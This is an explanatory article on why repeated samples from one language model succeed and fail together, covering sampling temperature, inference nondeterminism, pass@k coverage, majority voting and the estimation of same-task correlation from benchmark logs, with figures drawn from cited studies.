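# Correlated Errors Across Repeated Samples From the Same Language Model

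## What would it mean for repeated answers from one model to be independent?

A language model often gives different answers to the same request. In repeated sampling, developers run one model many times on the same task and use more than one of the results. This suits tasks where a program can easily check the answers, such as writing code or formal proofs. People also include repeated sampling in risk estimates, because extra attempts seem to make failure less likely. If one attempt fails one time in ten, and failures are assumed to be independent, two attempts would both fail one time in a hundred, and three would all fail one time in a thousand.

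Multiplying probabilities across attempts is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. Whether attempts by a single model are independent depends on what we already know. If we know the task and the model's chance of solving it, separate attempts are close to independent. If we don't know how difficult the task is, a first failure lowers our estimate of the chance that the second attempt will succeed.

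### How a model samples an answer

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, one at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, follow a single step in a toy customer-service system. The next token can start one of four actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. From the text so far the model computes a raw score z for each option, here 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

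p(option i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting outside the model's learned weights. The scores stay the same at every temperature, while the probabilities (rounded here) move a good deal:

| Next action | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

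The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains it. It appends the token to the text, and the model scores every candidate again, until the answer is complete. Each new set of scores depends on all the text before it, so one different token near the start can change the rest of the answer. In the toy system, one run looks up the order and another escalates the complaint. Many systems also shorten the list of candidates before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

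As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token. Greedy decoding always takes that token, so it involves no random draw, but on commercial servers it often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and computer arithmetic rounds differently when the order changes. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. In Thinking Machines' experiment, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 distinct completions, but all 1,000 runs gave the same completion once the engineers made the arithmetic insensitive to batch size. Rounding differences can affect accuracy as well as wording. According to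 *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, those in the early tokens of a reasoning model can grow into different chains of thought.

Users have lost some of their control over sampling settings. Google has deprecated temperature, top-k and top-p for recent models in its Flash line and requires developers to delete them from their requests. According to Google Cloud's page for *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores any custom value. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the same removal for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who retries a task with these models must use the settings the provider has chosen.

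Two answers sampled with the same prompt, weights and settings but fresh random numbers are independent: they come from the same probability distribution, and neither affects the other. Changing the temperature for both changes that distribution but leaves the answers independent. Reusing the random numbers makes them dependent. Hydari and Iqbal point out that two copies of a model with matched conditions and the same random seed produce the same answer token for token, so the second copy adds nothing.

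### Three uses of repeated attempts

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem ten times, and the right answer is 15. It answers 12 four times, 15 three times, and three other numbers once each. Whether the ten samples succeed depends on how the final answer is chosen from them.

If a checker can recognise a correct answer, the user can keep any of the three samples that pass. This use needs only one success in the batch and is usually measured by coverage, also written pass@k, which is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Wrong samples use computing time but do no other harm if the checker is sound.

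Without a checker, the user can take a majority vote, which here returns 12, a wrong answer. A vote succeeds only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. That can happen even when fewer than half the samples are right, since the errors may be spread over different answers, but it does not happen on this problem. In the third use, best-of-n selection, a scoring model or judge rates all ten samples and the user takes the one with the highest rating. This works only if the batch contains a correct sample and the scorer ranks it first.

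Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, argue for keeping coverage, voting and best-of-n separate because each depends on something different about the same samples. Coverage depends on how success rates vary from task to task, voting on how the answers to one question cluster, and best-of-n on the scorer. A correlation between successes and failures is therefore most directly relevant to coverage. It does not distinguish two wrong samples that both answer 12 from two that answer 12 and 17, although that difference can decide a vote.

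### Independent given the task, correlated across tasks

Let θ be the task success rate, the probability that one attempt by a given model, with a given prompt and settings, succeeds on one task. A task with a low θ is hard for this model under this checker, but it may be easy for another model. Let s be the average of θ over a set of tasks. A benchmark score from one attempt per task estimates s.

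The first claim is that repeated attempts are independent given the task. If so, each attempt at a fixed task is like a flip of the same weighted coin, with probability θ of success, and two attempts both fail with probability (1−θ)². This claim is about how answers are sampled, and it is plausible because each attempt uses fresh random numbers.

The second claim is that attempts remain independent when the task comes from a mixed set and nobody knows its θ. This is usually false, even when the first claim is exactly true. If someone draws a coin from a bag of differently weighted coins and flips it twice, the first flip doesn't affect the second. But a first tail suggests that the coin favours tails, so a second tail becomes more likely given what the observer knows. Similarly, a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one, but it changes what an observer should believe about the task. *Two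 Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) covers both cases in one model, in which calls are independent once θ is fixed but dependent overall because they share the same task.

The size of this dependence follows in a few lines. Write Y₁ and Y₂ for the outcomes of two attempts on the same randomly drawn task, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Given θ, both succeed with probability θ², so over the whole set E[Y₁Y₂] = E[θ²]. Each outcome has mean s. The covariance is therefore

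Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[θ²] − s² = Var(θ),

and since each outcome has variance s(1−s), the correlation is

ρ = Var(θ) / [s(1−s)].

This is the same-task correlation, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. Variation in θ is enough to produce it, even when no attempt affects another. Liu also splits the variance of a single outcome into two parts, s(1−s) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1−θ)]. The first part comes from differences between tasks and the second from chance within a task, so ρ is the share of the variance due to differences between tasks.

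Repeated attempts can be independent given the task but perfectly correlated across tasks. This happens with ideal greedy decoding, where there is no rounding noise. Every attempt at a task gives the same answer, so each task has θ equal to 0 or 1, Var(θ) equals s(1−s), and ρ is 1. The attempts are independent given the task only in the trivial sense that the outcome is already certain.

Bay and Yearick derive the two-stage picture, with a hidden θ followed by independent flips, from a milder assumption called exchangeability, which requires only that the order of the attempts not affect their joint probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any exchangeable pass/fail sequence that could be extended without limit behaves exactly as though someone had first drawn a θ and then flipped a θ-weighted coin for each attempt. It follows that ρ cannot be negative, so a failed attempt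 never makes the next one more likely to succeed.

### A worked example

To study the cost of retrying, *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) uses an example in which half the tasks have θ = 0.9 and half have θ = 0.1. The average success rate s is 0.5. Each task's θ differs from that average by 0.4, so Var(θ) = 0.4² = 0.16, and ρ = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks once each and solves 450 of the 500 easy tasks and 50 of the 500 hard ones. The 500 failures are 10% easy tasks and 90% hard ones, while the original set was half and half. If the success rates stay at 90% and 10% on a second attempt, the model solves 45 of the 50 remaining easy tasks and 45 of the 450 remaining hard ones. It therefore solves 90 of the 500 tasks it retries, so a retry fails with probability 0.82. The two attempts together solve 590 tasks, or 59%.

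A set where every task has θ = 0.5 has the same one-attempt score, so running each task once could not distinguish the two sets.

| | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | Every task at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same-task correlation ρ | 0.64 | 0 |
| Both attempts succeed | 41% | 25% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 18% | 50% |
| Both fail | 41% | 25% |
| Solved within two attempts | 59% | 75% |
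| Second fails, given that the first failed | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The 16-point gap between 75% and 59% equals Var(θ). For more than two attempts, Bay and Yearick prove that coverage is never higher than the independent formula 1−(1−s)ⁿ, and that it equals that formula only when every task has the same θ. After two failures in the mixed set, the probability that the next attempt fails rises further, to 0.89, because nearly 99% of the remaining tasks are hard ones.

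The value of ρ depends on the set of tasks as much as on the model. If the same example is restricted to its hard half, ρ drops to zero because every remaining task has θ = 0.1. Someone who could sort the tasks into hard and easy in advance could therefore treat the attempts within each group as independent, using a success probability of 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.5. A value of ρ applies to a new task only to the extent that the task resembles a random draw from the set used to calculate it.

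### The chance that a second attempt fails

Write q = 1−s for the probability that a single attempt on a randomly drawn task fails. Both of two attempts fail with probability E[(1−θ)²]. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = q² + Var(θ) = q² + ρq(1−q).

Dividing by q, the probability that the first fails, gives

**P(second fails | first failed) = q + ρ(1−q).**

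In the worked example this is 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.82, which matches the head count. When ρ = 0, the first failure has no effect and the second attempt fails with probability q, but when ρ = 1, the second attempt is certain to fail too. Equivalently, a retry after one failure succeeds with probability (1−ρ)s. Human reliability analysts use equations of this form for the dependence levels they assign to repeated operator errors.

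The independent calculation has the largest relative error when failures are rare. If q = 0.05 and, purely for illustration, ρ = 0.5, the independent calculation gives a 0.25% chance of two failures. The formula gives 0.05 × 0.525, or about 2.6%, which is roughly ten times higher. The actual value of ρ has to be measured from real sampling logs.

The formula covers one retry. Results over more attempts depend on the full distribution of θ, so they can differ between two sets with the same s and ρ. Suppose that 32% of tasks are certain successes, 32% are impossible and 36% have θ = 0.5. Like the set with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, this set has s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.64, and two attempts solve 59% of it. Ten attempts solve about 83% of the earlier set but only 68% of this one, because retries can't solve tasks with θ = 0.

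### Which retries the model covers

All of this applies to fresh attempts, which use the same model, prompt and settings each time and no information from earlier runs. Huang calls the corresponding policy for software agents a static retry. After a failure, the controller restores the original prompt and workspace and passes no feedback to the next attempt. An agent that reads the failed test output, or finds its own half-finished files, is working on a different problem with a different chance of success. That chance may be higher if the error message helps, or lower if the agent builds on a mistake, and the formula cannot be used to predict which.

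Even after a clean restart, independence given the task is still an assumption. Huang notes that resetting the prompt and workspace does not prove that the provider has cleared its caches, and Liu lists reused server state and correlated random streams among the ways the assumption can fail. Liu deliberately violated it on 128 mathematics problems, using a cache that served each fresh answer three times in a row. The first two calls then always agreed, so estimating ρ from them would have given a perfect correlation, however much the model's real answers varied. Also, if a live database or web page changes between runs, the second attempt is no longer a repeat of the first.

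Bay and Yearick allow for such effects with a second term, ρ_w, the correlation that remains between attempts on one fixed task, for instance because the success rate shifts from session to session. The total correlation is then ρ + (1−ρ)ρ_w. In the worked example, a ρ_w of 0.05 would raise the total only from 0.64 to about 0.66. When tasks differ that much, a modest correlation between attempts on the same task matters far less than not knowing which kind of task one faces.

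## How strongly do attempts by one model succeed and fail together?

Fresh attempts by one model are almost uncorrelated on a single fixed task but strongly correlated across a mixed set of tasks, with ρ between about 0.4 and 0.8 in most published logs. It is therefore a good approximation to treat attempts at a task as independent, with a fixed probability of success that varies widely between tasks.

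### Tests on a fixed task

Bay and Yearick tested whether a problem's success rate changes from one session to the next. They used a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions, at temperature 0.8. Success rates would differ slightly between sessions by luck even if θ never changed, so they subtracted the spread expected from luck. The remaining spread gave a within-task correlation ρ_w of 0.0007 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0009). For a problem with θ = 0.5, that is a typical shift of about 1.3 percentage points between sessions. Attempts pooled over all the problems had a correlation of 0.40, nearly all of it due to differences between problems.

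This evidence comes from one small model at one temperature. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) provides a rougher check using a small coding agent that attempted each of 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other, a difference well within what chance would give. The number of successes per task correlated at 0.92 between the sessions. If attempts are independent given the task, two sets of n attempts should correlate at nρ/[1+(n−1)ρ]. With n = 4 and the agent's ρ of about 0.66, the expected correlation is 0.89, so there is no sign that the tasks became easier or harder between sessions.

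The largest test used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can easily look up. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models. They measured each answer's error in orders of magnitude and split it into the model's average error on that question and a residual, which is the rest of that answer's error. Within a run, the correlation between the residuals of two answers to the same question ranged from −0.010 to +0.032 across models.

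That calculation subtracts the average of each run, so it removes anything that a whole run shares. A second comparison keeps these shared effects. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared the averages of real groups of thirty answers with those of groups assembled at random from all of a model's answers to the same question. The median difference in error was 0.005 orders of magnitude, and it was below 0.001 in a second data set where every run used the same prompts.

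Even different systems can look correlated merely because they face the same tasks. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) queried eight classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts. Correlations between pairs of classifiers ranged from −0.10 to 0.15 on a fixed prompt, but reached 0.69 when the prompts were pooled.

### What can link attempts on one task

Anything that every attempt shares, such as a fixed prompt, is already part of θ, so dependence given the task comes from things that only some attempts share. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main data, some runs used an older prompt and others a revised one. When they measured residuals against each question's average without adjusting for the run, the correlation for one model, Qwen3-8B, rose to 0.65. An analyst who didn't know about the prompt change could have concluded that the model's samples influence one another. Despite the high correlation,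 differences between runs made up only 5.5% of that model's total error variance.

Shared random seeds can also make a model's results depend on one another. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested repeated passes over questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. All three runs with shared seeds or shared prompts failed a test of independence, and no run with independent draws failed it. The test does not distinguish dependence between questions from dependence between passes.

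*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists serving routes and retrieval snapshots (stored copies of the documents a model searches) as links between attempts in live systems, in addition to caches and reused server state. Two attempts that read the same outdated snapshot may both repeat its error, while an attempt made after the snapshot is updated would not.

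Copied answers are easy to check for. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared a run of five responses per prompt with a separate run of 150 to make sure that the longer run did not contain the shorter one. Of 28,470 matched pairs of responses, 181 were identical for a Qwen model and 11 for a Gemma model. Such a count cannot rule out shared prompts or a shared snapshot, since those also affect answers that differ in wording.

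### When most of a run agrees on a wrong answer

For a given task, a model's sampled answers should be independent of one another, as should their success or failure. Independent samples will still often agree on a wrong answer if the model favours it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked whether samples agree on wrong answers more than such fixed preferences would produce, in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

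They had several runs of 32 or 50 answers for each question and selected the runs whose most common answer was wrong. For each selected run, they used the question's other runs to estimate how often the model is right and how its wrong answers are distributed. They then simulated runs by drawing every answer independently from those estimates, kept the ones whose most common answer was wrong, and compared the level of agreement in these simulated runs with that in the real ones.

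Suppose a run produces 32 answers, and 20 of them give the same wrong answer, 12. If the model also answers 12 about 60% of the time in other runs, independent draws explain the agreement. If it answers 12 only 30% of the time in other runs, something particular to this run must explain the extra agreement.

Fixed preferences were enough to explain the agreement between runs of five open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues sampled all five with the same procedure on GPQA-Diamond (a multiple-choice science test) and AIME (a mathematics competition with open answers). In all ten combinations of model and benchmark, the agreement simulated from fixed preferences was between 1.00 and 1.06 times the observed agreement. The small excess arises because they estimated each preference from only three other runs, and simulations with known preferences reproduced this excess.

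For the GPT-4.1 family, by contrast, fixed preferences produced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA-Diamond and only 59% to 78% on AIME. Low accuracy doesn't explain the gap, because the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B scored 22% on AIME, within the range of the GPT-4.1 models, and its ratio was 1.04.

The agreement among GPT-4.1's answers does not establish that its samples are dependent, because differences between prompts could also produce it. The answers came from a public data set that 53 people on a graduate course had collected, each with their own prompts, and the files record neither the temperature nor the exact model version. If one person's prompt steers the model towards one wrong answer and another person's towards a different one, answers within each run will agree more often than preferences averaged over everybody would predict. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences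 vary from run to run, the simulated agreement on AIME was 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed level, more than enough to account for the agreement that averaged preferences left unexplained.

Every GPT-4.1 result comes from that collection and every open-weight result comes from the controlled procedure, so both the model and the protocol differ in the comparison. Separating their effects would require sampling GPT-4.1 repeatedly with one prompt, or giving the open-weight models the 53 people's prompts. The Qwen3-8B case makes the prompts a plausible explanation for the difference.

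### Estimating ρ from a log

A log needs only the number of attempts and successes on each task. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of 100 tasks, with these results:

| Successes out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 40 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

There are 160 successes in 400 attempts, so the estimate of s is 0.4 and s(1−s) is 0.24. Next comes the variance within tasks. For a task with c successes in n attempts, c(n−c)/[n(n−1)] is the chance that two attempts picked at random consist of a success followed by a failure. Its expected value is θ(1−θ). Here it equals 0 for tasks with no successes or four, 0.25 for tasks with one or three, and 0.33 for tasks with two. The average over the 100 tasks is 0.108. Since ρ is the share of the variance that lies between tasks,

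ρ ≈ 1 − 0.108/0.24 = 0.55.

With two attempts per task, the same method amounts to counting the tasks where one attempt succeeds and the other fails. If D is the share of such tasks, ρ ≈ 1 − D/[2s(1−s)].

Bay and Yearick recommend a version from the analysis of variance, which also handles unequal numbers of attempts:

ρ ≈ (MS_between − MS_within) / [MS_between + (n₀−1)·MS_within]

MS_within is the variance within tasks, MS_between is n times the sample variance of the tasks' observed success rates, and n₀ is the average number of attempts per task. On this log, the estimate is also 0.55. They calculate its uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, since attempts on the same task are not separate evidence about how tasks differ. They also warn that the estimate can be unreliable when a model always or never solves many of the tasks, and they set negative values to zero.

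Dividing the variance of the observed success rates by s(1−s) overestimates the correlation. For this log it gives 0.66, which is too high because part of the difference between one success in four and three in four is luck. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula with the same flaw. Its ρ for GPT-5 on the easiest level of one benchmark falls from 0.797 with two trials per question to 0.774 with 64. Adding the noise of two trials back to the 64-trial figure gives 0.797, so the formula explains the whole fall. The error is negligible at 64 trials, and all the values below come from runs of that length.

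### Measured values

Bay and Yearick computed ρ from released logs of two Llama-3 models, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On grade-school mathematics, ρ was 0.47 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.41 for the 70-billion-parameter model. On competition problems, it was 0.48 for the smaller model and 0.61 for the larger one.

Mustahsan and colleagues tested agents, which work in several steps and may use tools such as web search, on two benchmarks. GAIA questions call for reasoning and tools, and FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. On 50 FRAMES questions, ρ ranged from 0.50 for GPT-5 with search to 0.74 for GPT-4o with search. (Their abstract gives the maximum as 0.71, the value for GPT-4o without search.) On 50 GAIA questions, ρ was between 0.67 and 0.77 for seven models, although their success rates ranged from 13% to 59%.

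Logs published in 2026 are mostly consistent with these results. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, ran four agents three times on each of its constructed worlds, with a new noise seed each time. Over 80 worlds, ρ was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for Gemini. For GPT and Claude, the two strongest agents, it was 0.45 and 0.55, but on only 20 worlds. For the small coding agent, variation within tasks accounts for 34% of the total, which implies a ρ of about 0.66. That agent failed all eight attempts on 83 of its 128 tasks and succeeded on all eight on 10.

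*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 0.78 for the scores of a Claude Sonnet agent that ran five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 19.3% of runs, and it passed all five runs on 13.8% of tasks. If the runs had been independent, each with a 19.3% chance of passing, it would have passed all five on about 0.03% of tasks. Based on one campaign's figures, about 13 of 50 randomly chosen tasks should have given varying results, but 23 of 50 did in another campaign with the same configuration. Those 50 tasks may have included a disproportionate number of unstable ones, or the agent's success rates may have changed between campaigns, which repeats within a single campaign could not have revealed.

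| Models | Tasks | ρ | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B and 70B | Mathematics | 0.41–0.61 | Bay and Yearick |
| Eight models | FRAMES | 0.50–0.74 | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| Seven models | GAIA, 50 questions | 0.67–0.77 | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek, Gemini | Scientific discovery | 0.66, 0.69 | *Unsatz* |
| GPT, Claude | Scientific discovery, 20 worlds | 0.45, 0.55 | *Unsatz* |
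| Claude Sonnet | Agent tasks (scores) | 0.78 | *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* |
| Small coding agent | Programming | about 0.66 | *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* |

Voice agents are an exception, because a failed first attempt is a much weaker predictor of failure on the second. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), differences between scenarios explained only 27% to 31% of the variance in whether an agent completed its task, and almost none of the variance in some other measures of the same conversations.

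A model's average score can stay steady across runs while its scores on individual tasks vary widely. *PLE* (2026), an engineering exam, ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on 85 tasks in each of seven harnesses, the software that lets a model act as an agent. In one harness the averages were 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6%, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Across the 595 combinations of task and harness, the score varied by an average of 15.4 points over the three runs, and in 105 of them it varied by 30 points or more.

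### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on every GAIA validation question at each of three difficulty levels. The last two columns below follow from their s and ρ. The retry column is (1−ρ)s, as before, and the other is the probability that two attempts have the same outcome, 1 − 2s(1−s)(1−ρ).

| Level | Model | Average success rate | ρ | Retry succeeds after a failure | Two attempts have the same outcome |
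|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 10% | 85% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 14% | 89% |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 8% | 88% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 14% | 87% |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 5% | 91% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 16% | 82% |

GPT-5 succeeds far more often at every level and also has the higher ρ, so retrying helps much less than its success rate suggests. At Level 1 it solves 62% of questions on a first attempt, but after a failure a second attempt succeeds only 14% of the time. The failures come mostly from questions it nearly always gets wrong.

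Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's ρ of 0.304 at Level 3 as inconsistent behaviour and GPT-5's 0.629 as an improvement in reliability. But as the last column shows, two attempts by GPT-4o at the same Level 3 question had the same outcome 91% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5, because GPT-4o almost always failed. GPT-4o's success rate s is only 6.6%, so the total variance is small and occasional successes on a few questions are enough to make ρ low. The estimate is also based on only 26 questions.

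Newer models do not always have a higher ρ. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the lowest ρ of the eight models and the highest success rate, 77%.

### What correlated samples do to an average

Correlation makes an average over many attempts less precise than the number of attempts suggests. If a model makes n attempts on one randomly drawn task, the variance of the share that succeed is

s(1−s)[1+(n−1)ρ]/n.

If the n attempts were independent, the variance of their average would be s(1−s)/n. The n correlated attempts estimate s as precisely as n/[1+(n−1)ρ] independent ones. Survey statisticians have long used this quantity, the effective number of samples, for people who live in the same household. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. For the Llama-3 logs that limit is between 1.6 and 2.5, so 10,000 attempts on one problem estimate the benchmark average about as precisely as one attempt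 on each of two problems.

For a fixed number of runs, using more tasks therefore gives a more precise estimate of average success than repeating each task more often. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. With 400 runs in total, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% smaller than 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks.

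The same arithmetic explains why averaging many numerical estimates from one model can help so little. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, ρ describes errors in orders of magnitude instead of successes, and its median over the 15 models is 0.906. Leaving aside the model's overall bias, averaging thirty answers shrinks only the remaining 0.094 of the variance and leaves 0.906 + 0.094/30, or about 0.909, so thirty answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Measured by average absolute error, teams of thirty improved on a single answer by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the answers to each question had scattered around the true value, the improvement would have been 74% to 79%. The improvement was small because each model has its own error on each question and every sample repeats it. Dependence between the answers does not explain it, since randomly assembled teams did no better. These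 models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with their thinking modes off, so the figure may not apply to reasoning models.

The effective number of samples is not the number of independent chances a model has to solve a problem. On the competition problems, the smaller Llama-3 model had an s of 0.27 and a limit of 2.1 effective samples. Two independent attempts with that s would solve about half of the problems, but the model solved 98% of them at least once within 10,000 attempts. The effective number also doesn't apply to measuring θ on one chosen task, because attempts on a single task are independent and each of the 10,000 counts as a full sample.

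### Why ρ is not a constant of a model

GPT-5 had a ρ of 0.745 on 50 questions from GAIA and 0.496 on 50 questions from FRAMES. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a wider gap for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which had a ρ of 0.84 on their main set of Fermi questions and 0.19 on questions about the number of objects in a container. The container set has only 15 questions, so 0.19 is a rough estimate. The median ρ across models was 0.887 on a set of science-competition questions and 0.763 on the container questions.

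Improving a model can move ρ in either direction. In the earlier set, half the tasks have θ = 0.9 and half have θ = 0.1, so ρ is 0.64. If a better model raises the hard half to 0.5, s becomes 0.7 and ρ falls to 0.19. If it instead raises the easy half to 1 and leaves the hard half at 0.1, s becomes 0.55 and ρ rises to 0.82. Both models are better than the original, but only the first makes retries much more useful.

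The value of ρ also depends on how attempts are grouped. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, repeated each of 432 configurations of a scientific agent five times and found that about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. The remaining 46% can't be used as ρ, because the groups are configurations, which differ in things like the instructions and the time limit, and the scores are pooled across three tasks. The result therefore provides little information about how strongly two attempts would fail together on a task drawn from a large set.

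Finally, mistakes in the checker also affect ρ. If the answer key is wrong for a question, every correct attempt is marked as a failure. Suppose a model has θ = 0.9 on every task, so that ρ is zero, but the key is wrong for 5% of the tasks. Those tasks appear to have θ = 0, so the measured s drops to 0.855 and ρ rises to 0.31. A judge that makes random mistakes lowers ρ instead, because it adds variation between attempts on the same task. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of the 529 questions in their main set because the models agreed with one another but disagreed with the key. They could check the value independently for four of these, and the models were right each time. Removing all 29 reduced the average error that the models shared on a question by only 5.3%, so a faulty key explains little of the shared error in that data set. On a benchmark that a model has nearly solved, bad keys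 could account for most of the remaining failures.

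## How much does another attempt help when success can be checked?

When a checker can reliably recognise success, another attempt can only help, but it usually helps far less than the average success rate suggests. GPT-5 completed 59.7% of a set of 500 coding tasks on the first attempt and 70.0% within four. If every attempt had independently had a 59.7% chance of success on each task, four attempts would have completed about 97%. The first attempt solves most of the easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to tasks that the model rarely or never solves.

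### Why coverage falls short of the independent formula

Suppose that the checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, which real test suites don't always do. Attempts are independent given the task, so a task with success rate θ remains unsolved after k attempts with probability (1−θ)ᵏ. Averaging over the tasks gives the coverage:

**pass@k = 1 − E[(1−θ)ᵏ]**

The independent formula, 1 − (1−s)ᵏ, averages the success rates before taking the power, which gives a higher figure when tasks differ in difficulty. If every task has θ = 0.5, ten attempts leave only 0.1% of the tasks unsolved. If half the tasks instead have θ = 0.9 and the other half have θ = 0.1, s is unchanged, but ten attempts leave 35% of the harder half unsolved. This loss is much larger than the gain on the easier half, which is at most 0.1 percentage points because the model was already solving nearly all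 of those tasks.

The function (1−θ)ᵏ is convex in θ for k ≥ 2. By Jensen's inequality, its average is therefore at least its value at s, the average of θ, so E[(1−θ)ᵏ] ≥ (1−s)ᵏ. Bay and Yearick add that moving the success rates further apart without changing their average can never raise coverage.

### Estimating coverage from a log

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make exactly k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. A longer log gives a more precise estimate. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used a formula from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. For a task with c successes in N attempts, the estimate is

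1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the log are all failures. Averaging the estimate over the tasks gives an unbiased value of pass@k for any k up to N.

The earlier log of 100 tasks with four attempts each had 40 tasks with no successes, 15 with one, 10 with two, 15 with three and 20 with four. For pass@2, a task with one success counts as 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs of attempts include the success. A task with two successes counts as 5/6. The full results are:

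| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated coverage | 40% | 51% | 56% | 60% |
| Independent formula | 40% | 64% | 78% | 87% |

A simpler method replaces θ with the observed rate c/N, but Huang notes that this estimate is biased downwards. Here it would give 55% for four attempts instead of 60%.

The last step of such a curve is the least reliable. When k reaches N, only tasks with exactly one success in the log can add to coverage, and each adds 1/N of a task. The rise from 56% to 60% comes entirely from the 15 tasks the model solved once.

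### Coverage over thousands of attempts

Brown and colleagues measured coverage over four orders of magnitude, from one attempt per task to 10,000. They used mathematics problems, formal proofs, programming contests (CodeContests) and real software issues (SWE-bench Lite). Some of their results, with the one-attempt figure for Llama-3 taken from Bay and Yearick's analysis of the same logs, were:

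| Model | Tasks | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Competition mathematics | 27% | 98.4% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | Competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

Many attempts by a weak model can therefore beat one attempt by a strong model. The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43% of the issues. Retrying could also be cheaper. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%. A single attempt by GPT-4o cost $39 in total and solved 24.0%, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

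However, the gains came slowly. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, coverage would reach 98% after 13 attempts. Llama-3-8B reached only 82.9% after 100, and after 10,000 it had not solved two of the 128 problems. For several models, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points to coverage. Brown and colleagues fitted most of the curves with an exponentiated power law, log(coverage) ≈ akᵇ, where b is negative, but some curves, such as Llama-3-8B's on formal proofs, didn't follow it closely.

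### Why a power law appears

The power law is puzzling because on any single task, the chance of having had no success falls exponentially with the number of attempts. When θ = 0.1, for example, it halves about every seven attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that an average over many exponential curves can follow a power law if enough tasks have success rates close to zero.

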